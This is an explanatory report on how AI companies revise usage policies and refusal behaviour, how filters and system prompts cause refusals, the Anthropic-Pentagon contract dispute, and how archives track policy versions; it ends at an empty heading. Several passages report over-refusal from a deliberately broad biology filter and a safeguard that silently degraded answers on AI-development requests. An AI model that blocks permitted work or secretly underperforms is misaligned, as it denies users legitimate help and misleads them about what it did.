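# How AI companies revise their usage policies and refusal messages, and how outsiders can track the changes

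## What decides whether an AI model refuses

Companies that offer AI models to the public publish rules on what people may do with them, and the models turn down some requests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both published new versions of their rules in October 2026. A refusal is a response that does not deliver what the user asked for, whether or not it is worded as a refusal. A stricter answer often has a cause other than a stricter rule, because several mechanisms affect how a model responds to a request. Different people control these mechanisms, and any one of them can change while the others stay the same.

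### How a usage policy binds people

A usage policy, which many companies call an acceptable use policy, is a company's binding set of rules on what people may do with its AI products. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and sorted their prohibitions into 127 categories. Anthropic's policy named 69 of these categories, OpenAI's named 46, and that of the AI search company Perplexity named 12. Twenty-six developers explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, but only eight restricted medical advice. All 30 also prohibited unlawful content in general, so a low count did not make a policy permissive. Companies have since rewritten their policies, so these counts are out of date, but the legal mechanism that Klyman described is still in use.

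Developers make a usage policy binding by writing it into their terms of service or into the copyright licence for a model. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract that includes the acceptable use policy, and users agree to it by using the service. Licences matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Twelve of the 30 developers released their main models this way. They had few ways to see what people did with a downloaded copy, and it was unclear whether copyright covers a model, so Klyman considered their policies much harder to enforce.

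The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits input to Claude, including people who use it through another company's app. Anthropic may warn suspected violators, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, which may include accounts banned for breaching its other terms.

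The developer alone writes these rules. Large customers can sometimes negotiate exceptions, but individual users cannot. Revisions tend to be infrequent and announced in advance. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, describes the revision as yearly and gives 12 November as the effective date. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has an entry for 21 October and an effective date of 20 November. The previous version stayed in force until then, according to OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies*.

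All the penalties in such a policy apply to a person or an account. The model's reply to a particular question depends on other things.

### From the request to the screen

An AI company usually has a view on how its model should handle a question such as how much ibuprofen someone can take in a day. Some companies publish their views as behaviour guidelines, which describe how the model should act, including when and how it should decline. OpenAI calls its guidelines the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Klyman distinguishes behaviour guidelines, which apply to the model, from usage policies, which apply to users.

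A model's training need not match its company's usage policy. Many developers, for example, train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate rude text. A company can also prohibit a use but still want its model to answer a question that could serve that use. In its first Model Spec, from 2024, OpenAI gave the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods, and the ideal response was to list them. A thief could send the same question, but OpenAI classed that as human misuse, which it would handle under its usage policies, possibly with action against the account.

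Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, the company's guidelines for its models, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI usually writes it to describe the model behaviour it is aiming for zero to three months ahead, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Some rules are fixed limits that neither app developers nor users can override. Others are defaults, which apply until someone gives a different instruction.

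Guidelines affect a model's answers only once the model has been trained to follow them. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Developers also remove material from the training data. Klyman recounts that OpenAI reduced the erotic content in the training data for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and then trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice.

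OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025) that the models in service do not yet fully reflect the guidelines, and it gives several reasons. Training may lag behind the latest text or accidentally teach conflicting behaviour. It also cannot cover every situation that users produce, and a model may apply what it learned to new situations in ways nobody intended. Guidelines are therefore much better evidence of what a company wants than of what its model currently does. Only the company can change the trained behaviour of a model that it hosts, and it has to train and release a new version to do so.

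A system prompt is much easier to change. It is a set of standing instructions that the company or an app developer places before the user's conversation. Under the OpenAI guidelines, the developer's instructions override the user's when the two conflict, within the fixed limits. For example, a pharmacy chain could instruct its assistant to send every question about doses to a pharmacist. The assistant would then refuse to tell a customer how much ibuprofen to take because of the system prompt, not because of a usage policy or its training. Since the system prompt is ordinary text, the chain could remove the instruction the same afternoon.

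A separate program, called a filter, may also check prompts or outputs and can block them regardless of what the model would have written. Anthropic runs filters on every request to its Fable models, the most capable Claude models on general release. They cover offensive hacking techniques, much of the biology that could be used for both research and weapons, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a blocked request usually goes to a less capable Claude model, which answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't type can trigger them.

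Filters can differ between users and between apps. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly violate its policies. App developers can also add filters. The education company Skill Struck runs pupils' messages through OpenAI's moderation system before they reach Anthropic's model, Claude. Skill Struck's *FAQ* (2026) warns teachers that a message about monsters or death may fail moderation but pass when they try it in Claude directly.

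A filter takes longer to change than a system prompt because the company has to retrain and test it. Anthropic spent several weeks revising its biology filter in the summer of 2026. It says it updated the filter on its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Until they did, the same health question could get a different answer depending on which company's servers handled it.

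The last step is the message the user sees. The Claude apps show a notice that the model has switched and a label with the name of the model that answered. A developer who builds on Claude receives a code instead. Anthropic explains in a billing guide for developers that a filter's block and the model's own refusal both return the code "refusal", with a further field to identify the filter. The developer decides what, if anything, to tell the user, and can change that message at any time.

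The reason a refusal gives is therefore an uncertain guide to its cause. In the forum thread *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked under …*, a user of the code editor Cursor posted a message that attributed a block to Anthropic's usage policy. A reply suggested that ordinary work can trigger the block, and mentioned someone building a game whose code used words like "explode". The error "Output blocked by content filtering policy" generally arises from efforts to stop Claude reproducing existing works, according to Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, although the wording of the error suggests that the content was offensive.

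### Three changes to one answer

The question about ibuprofen can now serve to separate three events that users, and sometimes journalists, run together.

A usage policy can change without changing how the model behaves. Anthropic said in October that it had clarified its requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health. Under its current policy, recommending or adjusting a medication, "including dose", is a high-risk recommendation. A qualified person must review the recommendation before it goes to someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI produced it. General information, such as how a treatment works, is exempt. A telehealth firm that uses Claude to suggest doses for its patients may have to hire clinicians to comply. But the clause places duties on the firm and gives no instructions to the model, so Claude could describe the usual dose of ibuprofen in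 the same words before and after the clause takes effect.

OpenAI likewise directs its clause on licensed advice at people who build or offer AI tools that give others tailored advice, so the clause is not aimed at someone who asks ChatGPT about their own medication. Sometimes a revision does not change the rules. When Anthropic reworded its section on surveillance in 2025, it said the update did not change what it allowed or prohibited.

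A model's behaviour can also change while the usage policy stays the same. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote the written rules the filter learns from, produced new training data and retrained the filter. In the company's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. It expected users to notice the difference on everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means. A question about a dose is similar, although Anthropic did not list it. The change did not come from the usage policy, which was not revised until October, a year after its previous revision.

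The 85% measures how often the system switched models. Before August, many of the people affected would still have received an answer, but from the weaker model. A tester who recorded only "answered" or "refused" could therefore have missed most of the change.

A refusal's wording can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose in spring the assistant replies to the ibuprofen question with "I can't help with that", and by autumn it explains that doses depend on a person's health and suggests a pharmacist. The autumn reply is kinder and perhaps more useful, but the user still doesn't have a dose. If the reply also gave the maximum dose printed on the packet and withheld only an adjustment for the user's kidney disease, the behaviour would have changed too. That reply would be a safe completion, an answer that gives the safe part of what the user asked for and withholds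 the harmful detail.

Real cases often combine a change in what users are told with a change in how their requests are handled. Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that, without notifying users, made it less effective on requests about developing advanced AI. After an outcry in June 2026, Anthropic made the safeguard visible. The blogger Simon Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed this but regretted that the restricted category remained. The revision also changed how these requests were handled, because users now received a reply from an older model instead of a deliberately weakened one from Fable.

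### Blocks and violations

Someone whose question about ibuprofen is blocked has not necessarily broken a rule. Anthropic states in its policy that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". It deliberately makes its biology filter broad enough to block what it calls a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. It also runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences that give approved customers adjusted filters. The system can therefore block a request from one customer and allow the same request from another, although the same policy applies to both.

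An over-refusal occurs when a system declines a harmless request that the rules allow. Developers have measured this for some time. Klyman quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, a 2024 model, which describes tests for harmless prompts that the model wrongly treats as violations of the usage policy. Anthropic knowingly accepted a high rate of over-refusals with the Fable 5 biology filter, and these errors largely affected users who had done nothing wrong. The company argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

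An AI model may answer a request that the usage policy prohibits. Anthropic acknowledges that its detection systems miss some harmful content. Someone who gets Claude to write a phishing email has violated the policy even if no filter caught it, and may later lose their account.

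## How companies revise their usage policies

A company may close someone's account under a different policy from the one they accepted when they opened it. OpenAI keeps a changelog at the foot of its usage policy, with 14 entries dated from February 2021 to October 2026. Nine predate the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, when OpenAI was changing its rules every two or three months. It has logged only five revisions in the four years since, but several were rewrites of the whole document.

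### From reviewing apps to monitoring users

OpenAI's first customers were developers who built apps on its models, and its first rules covered types of app. On 26 February 2021, it clarified that developers could not build tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later it added detailed case-by-case requirements, and in August it added information on code generation. In November 2021 it added a section on content, revised its lists of disallowed uses and uses it almost always approved, and renamed the document from "Use case guidelines" to "Usage guidelines". It simplified the rules for copywriting and article-writing tools in January 2022. In March it reorganised the document around its App Review procedure, and in June it sorted apps into categories with requirements for each.

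Within a few months OpenAI had dropped most of this. From 25 October 2022, developers who followed the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an app. On 9 November the company stopped requiring developers to register their apps and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

Ending App Review was a bigger change than any rewording in the list. Under App Review, OpenAI could reject an app before anyone used it. Since then it has mostly let people start without approval and acted against violations afterwards, as Anthropic does. OpenAI gave no reason in the changelog. Case-by-case review would probably have been unable to handle the surge of users when ChatGPT launched three weeks later, but that is an inference from the dates.

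In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on use cases and its rules on content into a single policy, with more specific guidance on industries it considered high-risk. It rewrote the policy in January 2024 to make it clearer and to give more guidance for particular services. In January 2025 it clarified what applicable laws prohibit. In October 2025 it moved away from service-specific guidance and adopted one set of rules for all its products.

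Such short entries are a poor guide to what a revision changed. The January 2024 entry does not mention that the rewrite removed an explicit ban on military use, which reporters noticed within days. Readers can also overestimate a revision. Some lawyers celebrated the October 2025 version as an outright ban on legal advice from ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) calls that reading premature and inaccurate, because the update was more a change in wording than a ban and ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request.

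Outsiders have offered two explanations for the October 2025 wording. Bloomberg's reporters saw it as OpenAI's attempt to protect itself from liability. The law firm Baker Donelson pointed to new laws in California and other states that require licensed professionals to oversee AI in health care, and noted that Anthropic had announced similar revisions that August. Both explanations could be true, since a new law is also a new source of liability. OpenAI did not mention either explanation in its own entry.

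OpenAI gave a better explanation for its October 2026 revision. The most detailed new passage prohibits people from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to train alternatives to or substitutes for its products. The ban covers writing training data and tasks, scoring or ranking answers for use in training, and choosing which data to train on. It applies even to someone who does this work for another party and never trains a model. OpenAI still permits research, software development and benchmarking within those limits. It justifies the ban by saying that training on its outputs can transfer capabilities to another model without the accompanying safeguards.

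That worry is reasonable, but it does not explain why the ban covers only models that would compete with ChatGPT, since a capable model without safeguards is dangerous whether or not it competes. Commercial interest explains that limit better than safety does.

The same revision clarified protections for children and teenagers. It also extended the human review rule beyond high-stakes decisions to steps such as transactions and submissions, and required OpenAI's approval for intermediary services that give third parties direct access to its models. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) gives two general reasons for revising, to avoid rules that are "overly restrictive" and to strengthen protection for users, and almost any change would fit one or the other.

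### Anthropic's revisions and its reasons for them

Anthropic is easier to follow because it announced and explained its 2024, 2025 and 2026 revisions in blog posts. The version history lists five versions. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) gives their effective dates as 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. The company describes its revisions as yearly, but the last two versions each came about 14 months after the one before.

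Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), the post about the first June 2024 version, attributes the changes to the practical uses of the company's models, changing laws, and the growing capability of both the models and the tools for detecting misuse. Anthropic merged its separate lists of prohibited uses and prohibited business cases into one list for everybody. It also added safety requirements for high-risk uses, such as healthcare decisions and legal guidance, and prohibited using biometric data to infer someone's race or religion.

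Other parts of the same revision loosened the rules. Organisations could now build products for minors on Anthropic's models if they added certain safety features and disclosed that they were using AI. Law enforcement authorities in more countries could use the models for a few tasks, such as call-centre support and summarising documents. Neither "stricter" nor "more permissive" therefore accurately describes the 2024 version as a whole, or its successors.

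User feedback can lead a company to loosen its policies, as it did with Anthropic's rules on politics. In 2024 Anthropic specified that nobody could use its products to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to solicit votes or donations. In August 2025 it acknowledged complaints that this blanket ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, and narrowed the ban to uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that targeted voters and campaigns. The 2026 version also dropped the general ban on targeting voters with personal data. Over the same period, OpenAI continued to prohibit political campaigning and lobbying.

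New products and evidence of misuse prompted other changes. By August 2025 Anthropic had released tools that let Claude write software and operate a computer, and earlier that year it had published a report on malicious uses of Claude. It cited both when it added a section to its usage policy on attacks against computers and networks. At the same time, it limited its high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses, because more companies had begun to use Claude internally.

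Anthropic said it revised its policy in 2026 because Claude now does longer and more independent work, and because of misuse it had observed over a year. Private companies, state-run media and official propaganda departments had all used Claude to run fake news sites and large groups of fake accounts. The previous policy already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so Anthropic combined them into one. It had also found several attempts to develop guidance or control software for weapons, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese account of a story in The Verge. The weapons section now explicitly covers software, components and the arming of drones.

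Anthropic said that most of the 2026 changes clarified existing rules. That is a fair account of the section on fake accounts, but other changes were substantive; some tightened the policy and others loosened it. Rijo points out that the company used to reserve the right to act when it learned of a violation, and can now act when it suspects one. It also gained milder options, such as a warning. Publishers who automatically generate content for the public no longer face the high-risk requirements of human review and disclosure.

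A clarification can matter even when it doesn't change the rules. Cornelißen (2026) warns in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, that a customer or a firm's own lawyers can now cite the explicit wording against the firm. For instance, a company that analyses its employees' messages may have been in breach for years without anyone pointing to a sentence that said so.

The clause that made headlines prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It does not cover ordinary complaints, challenges to the model, dark themes in fiction, or testing and research. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* mocked the company for standing up for "poor, beleaguered Claude". Anthropic told The Verge that it would enforce the clause mainly by ending conversations, but did not make clear when it might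 ban a user. Cornelißen considers the clause the least important part of the revision for companies that build on Claude, which seems right given the enforcement Anthropic has described so far.

Google has also presented a revision as a clarification. In December 2024 it rewrote its generative AI policy to state that customers could use its models for automated decisions in high-risk areas, such as employment or housing, if a human supervised them. Google said this had always been its position. Meta instead attaches a policy to the licence for each generation of its downloadable Llama models, so a new release can come with new rules while people who keep an older model remain under the old ones.

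### Exceptions for governments and approved partners

Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions in its published usage policy to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The policy does not list these customers or their terms.

OpenAI's current policy prohibits national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses unless the company has reviewed and approved them. It may also grant partners exceptions to other rules case by case, based on the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards in place and the partner's commitments. Each exception covers only that partner and that use. Every national security customer must keep people in control of high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and may not use the tools for mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI had published these principles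 before it added them to the usage policy in October 2026.

In November 2024, Meta made an exception to Llama's public usage policy, which prohibited military use, and allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use the model.

An outsider who reads only a company's public usage policy can get a false picture of what the company permits. Anthropic's current policy bars users from developing weapons and from using Claude to track people for "battlefield management". Yet the company's chief executive said in February 2026 that the US military was using Claude extensively for operational planning and cyber operations. A separate contract covered this use, and a dispute over that contract became public the same month.

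### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

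In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion.

Amodei refused on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that military decisions belong to the department and not to private companies. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical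 to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He said the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve reliability.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it was asking only to use the model "for all lawful purposes". According to Zeale, Emil Michael, an undersecretary, argued that mass domestic surveillance was already unlawful, so the department would never engage in it.

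If Michael was right about the law, a contractual ban on such surveillance would not have restricted the department any further. If Amodei was right that the government may lawfully buy and combine data on this scale, the ban prohibited something legal, and "all lawful purposes" would have removed that restriction. The two men may also have meant different things by "surveillance". Fortune (2026) observed that the dispute could depend on how each side defined that word and "autonomous" in practice. Anthropic told the magazine that the department's latest compromise came with legal language that would let the department ignore the safeguards at will.

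On 27 February Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei had described this as a label for US adversaries that the government had never applied to an American company. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that it had not yet heard directly from the department or the White House about the state of the negotiations. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

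The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August as a violation of the company's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

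The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. A 2018 procurement law lets an excluded supplier petition that court within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust. She spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", meaning that a supplier that had set two limits might set more. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department that distrusted a supplier could simply stop buying from it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. Swingle answered that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

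On 25 September the court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court had widened what can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

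None of this changed the public usage policy. The pressure concerned a contract that outsiders could not read. Anthropic issued no new version of the policy between September 2025 and October 2026, when it announced one that spelled out the bans on weapons and surveillance in more detail.

Even so, *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, lists the dispute as a modification of Anthropic's usage policy on 27 February. According to a note at the end, the record is an editorial entry and was not produced by comparing texts. Anyone who counted revisions from the database without opening the record would count one that did not happen. The record also dates the designation to 27 February, when Hegseth announced it on X, rather than 3 March, when he formally made it.

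### How much notice users get

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given about a month between publishing a revision and applying it.

| Revision | Published | In force | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 10 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 27 days |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 15 August 2025 | 15 September 2025 | 31 days |
| OpenAI, 2025 | by 3 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 | at least 26 days |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 35 days |
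| OpenAI, 2026 | 21 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 30 days |

The figure for OpenAI in 2025 is a minimum because it depends on a copy of the policy, found by chance, that someone printed on 3 October 2025. The copy, which the data company Databricks keeps among its documents, already includes OpenAI's changelog entry for 29 October, so that entry's date is the effective date. The entry for 21 October 2026 uses the publication date and gives the effective date in its text. Someone who assumed that all the changelog's dates were of the same kind would misdate one of these revisions by about a month.

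A month's notice is useful only to people who hear about it. Anthropic promises to email customers when it updates the Usage Policy or its commercial terms. OpenAI invites readers of its policy to fill in a form if they want to keep up with changes. Business customers have a particular reason to fill it in, because OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the usage policies part of the contract, so a firm can become bound by a new version without signing anything new.

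American contract law sets no general notice period for changes, but it limits a company's ability to impose new terms by quietly posting them. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a telephone customer was not bound by changes the company had only posted on its website, because he had no duty to keep checking the site. Companies therefore notify their customers and treat continued use as acceptance. Courts often uphold this if the notice was clear enough.

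European consumers have firmer rights. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a clause that lets a company change the contract without a valid reason stated in it might not bind the consumer. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers changes to digital services such as chatbots, including paid services and many that people get in exchange for personal data. The company may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service up to standard only for a valid reason given in the contract, at no extra cost, and after telling the consumer clearly. If a change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must give notice "reasonably in advance", and the consumer can leave without charge within 30 days.

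This directive covers the service as well as the document, so it could in principle apply to a stricter filter that blocks answers a subscriber used to get, even if the usage policy stays the same. The subscriber would have to show that the loss was more than minor, which would be difficult if the filter affected only an occasional question. Business customers cannot rely on the directive.

Two newer EU laws add only limited protections for chatbot users. The Digital Services Act requires providers of intermediary services to inform users of significant changes to their terms. It was written for services that carry, store or help people find other people's content, so it fits a chatbot's search function more naturally than the answers the chatbot composes itself. The AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to keep up-to-date documentation, including the applicable acceptable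 use policies, for the regulator and for developers who build on the models. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, but it gives chatbot users no right to advance notice when the policy changes.

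## Finding earlier versions of a policy

A new version of a usage policy normally replaces the old one at the same web address. To find the earlier text, it makes sense to try the company's own archive first, then independent archives, then copies that customers and researchers have kept. The safest way to track future revisions is to start saving copies now. A dated copy of a web page records only what one server sent to one visitor at one moment.

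### The company's own archive

The quickest way to find an earlier version is to follow a link on the current policy. OpenAI puts a "Previous Version" link beside the effective date of its policy. Anthropic's archived pages have the same kind of link, so a reader can step back through them one version at a time. The addresses of those pages contain codes instead of dates, so readers can't guess the address of a missing version. OpenAI keeps its business terms of November 2023 on a page labelled as archived, with the month in the address, which makes them easier to find.

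A company's archive can be incomplete or ambiguous in ways that are hard to notice. Anthropic hosts two archived pages with the same effective date, 6 June 2024, and the same list of prohibitions, but only one contains the paragraph that allows tailored restrictions for certain government customers. Neither page gives the date of the change. Rijo's list of Anthropic's versions includes one from 26 June 2024, so Anthropic probably added the paragraph then. Anyone who found only the later page would wrongly conclude that the exception already existed on 6 June.

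Both pages also have a 2026 copyright line, and the menu on one lists Fable, a family of models that did not exist in 2024. They are current web pages containing old text, which Anthropic could edit at any time. There is no particular reason to suspect it of doing so, but the company would be a party to a dispute over a policy's earlier wording, so a copy outside its control is better evidence.

Links to old versions can also disappear. In early October 2025, a banner on OpenAI's policy linked to the previous version, but the banner is missing from a printout dated 7 November. The changelog was on the page on both dates, but it only summarises old versions in a sentence or two.

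### Open Terms Archive

Open Terms Archive is a project that develops free software for tracking the terms of online services and publishes the results. A contributor first writes a declaration, a short file that gives the address of a document and the part of the page that contains it. Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* describes what happens next:

1. The software fetches the page on a schedule and keeps the raw copy as a snapshot.
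2. It extracts the declared part of the page and removes leftovers such as adverts and navigation links.
3. It filters out anything that changes constantly, such as tracking codes inside links.
4. If the remaining text differs from the last stored text, it saves a new version.

The name of each saved file gives the date and time, as the examples on Open Terms Archive's home page show.

Cleaning prevents false alarms. Open Terms Archive's *Terms reference* gives the example of a user agreement with a menu that lists other policies and annual transparency reports. Unless the declaration excludes the menu, the software saves a new "version" of the agreement whenever the company adds a report. Similarly, on 25 June 2026 the commercial tracker ConductAtlas logged a change to OpenAI's policy when a list of interface languages disappeared from the top of the page. It noted that the rules were the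 same, but still gave the change an "effective date" of 25 June, which was only the day it detected the change. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for that date.

Cleaning can also remove a real clause from the stored version if a declaration selects the wrong part of a page. Open Terms Archive keeps the raw snapshots, so contributors can correct the declaration and extract the text again.

Tracking sometimes fails. According to Open Terms Archive's *Declarations maintenance*, the archive's software records nothing if a company moves a document or denies access to it. If the company redesigns the page, the software may fetch it but fail to find the text. By default, the software does not run a page's scripts, so a policy that appears only after scripts have run needs a special setting. A long gap between two versions may therefore mean that the policy was stable or that the tracking was broken.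 Before concluding that nothing changed, a researcher should check that the software was still fetching the page during the gap.

Two of the project's collections cover generative AI. Both follow English-language documents and fetch them twice a day.

| | Generative AI Contrib | GenAI Governance Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 48 | 12 |
| Documents | 141 | 56 |
| Tracking began | 26 September 2023 | 11 November 2025 |
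| Jurisdictions | EU and China | EU |
| Maintained by | Volunteers | University of Bremen |

Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, which began as a project at the Sciences Po law school in Paris, is apparently still active, although its page gives 1 December 2025 as the end of tracking. Open Terms Archive's data file on all its collections lists a second tracking period for it, which starts on 2 December 2025 and has no end date. The server moved from London to Dublin, and the end date on the page probably refers only to the London server. The narrower Open Terms Archive collection in Bremen, which began three weeks before that end date, is therefore apparently not a replacement.

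A researcher who used only the Bremen collection would miss at least 36 services, the coverage of China and more than two years of history that the wider collection includes. For example, the Bremen collection cannot show when OpenAI published its October 2025 policy, because tracking began two weeks after that policy took effect. Its advantage is that a university research group maintains it, whereas the wider collection depends on volunteers to repair broken declarations.

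Even the wider collection does not go back to 2023 for every service. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI — October 23, 2023 dataset* (2023) covered 13 providers. By 2025 the page for *Generative AI*, an earlier name for the collection, listed 40 services. For services added later, the collection has no earlier versions unless someone imported them from another archive.

The Bremen group also runs the Platform Governance Archive, an older repository of the rules of major social media platforms. Its current collection on Open Terms Archive dates from April 2022, and Open Terms Archive's *Collections* listed 23 services and 103 documents in it. The archive is useful when an AI product is part of a social network, since the network's own rules may also apply.

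### The Wayback Machine

The Wayback Machine is usually the best place to look for versions from before September 2023 and for pages that nobody declared. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, runs this public archive of web pages. It saves copies using crawlers, which are programs that follow links from page to page, and anyone can ask it to save a page immediately. Entering a page's address brings up a calendar of its captures. Each capture's own address contains a 14-digit timestamp that gives the year, month, day, hour, minute and second in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

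The crawlers do not visit every policy on a regular schedule. A well-known page may have several captures in one day, and an obscure one may have none for months. If there is no capture for the requested moment, the Wayback Machine opens the nearest one. The date in the link may therefore differ from the date of the capture that opens, and the capture's date is the correct one to use.

A capture can also show text from a different date than the one on its label. The Wayback Machine stores a page's files separately and may combine files from different dates when it displays the page, so if a policy's text loads from its own file, the words may be older or newer than the date at the top. Pages that rely heavily on scripts may come out blank. Companies can block the crawlers or ask the Internet Archive to exclude their pages, and the crawlers cannot capture notices that appear only after a user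 logs in. A missing capture is therefore very weak evidence that a page did not exist.

Many web archives store their captures in WARC, a format developed from the Internet Archive's own. *Website snapshots (WARC)*, a guide from the digital preservation company LIBNOVA, explains that a WARC file can hold short records of duplicates as well as full copies. A duplicate record can be as useful as a second copy for dating a policy, because it shows that the crawler returned and found the same content.

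### Copies kept by customers and researchers

Business customers have a reason to keep the rules that bind them, and some post their copies online. Searching for a distinctive sentence from the old policy, in quotation marks, sometimes finds these copies. They are harder to authenticate than an archive's captures, because a PDF is easy to edit and its date usually comes from the clock of the computer that made it. Researchers who study terms of service may also help. AIAL's *Terms of (Ab)Use*, a study of the terms that generative AI services impose on consumers, lists the documents it analysed.

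Databricks' PDF of OpenAI's usage policy dates from 3 October 2025. Each page has "10/3/25, 4:13 PM" at the foot, which would mean 10 March in the European order, but the list of OpenAI's latest models at the end includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The time is slightly uncertain because the printout gives no time zone.

The PDF proves that the policy was public well before 29 October, the effective date in OpenAI's changelog, but it doesn't show when OpenAI first posted the text. To estimate that, the researcher needs the latest available capture of the previous text. OpenAI must have posted the new text between that capture and the PDF. An archive that fetched the page twice a day without a failure could narrow the interval to about 12 hours.

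Databricks also kept a printout of OpenAI's policy from 7 November 2025, with the same effective date. In October, OpenAI had written that it holds people accountable for "appropriate use of our services", but by November it had changed this to "inappropriate use". OpenAI was probably correcting a mistake, and it did not log the change. The change is trivial, but two different texts now share the effective date of 29 October 2025, and only the capture time distinguishes them.

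For the 2026 revision, the changelog entry gives the publication date instead. A copy of OpenAI's live page from 2 November already contained the new text, 18 days before it took effect. An operator of a service that resells access to OpenAI's models who checked the page that day would have read that such services need OpenAI's approval, although that version was not yet in force. The applicable text was behind the "Previous Version" link. The rules for a particular day are those in the latest version whose effective date had arrived by then, whatever the live page showed.

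OpenAI's help article about the revision is harder to date. One copy says only "Updated: 23 days ago", which can't be converted to a date unless the person who saved it also noted the day. After 20 November, OpenAI retitled the article and changed it to the past tense. The October 2025 PDF links to the same article number for an explanation of that year's changes, so OpenAI has evidently reused the address. A reader who follows that link today will find an explanation of the 2026 revision.

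### Regional editions and moved pages

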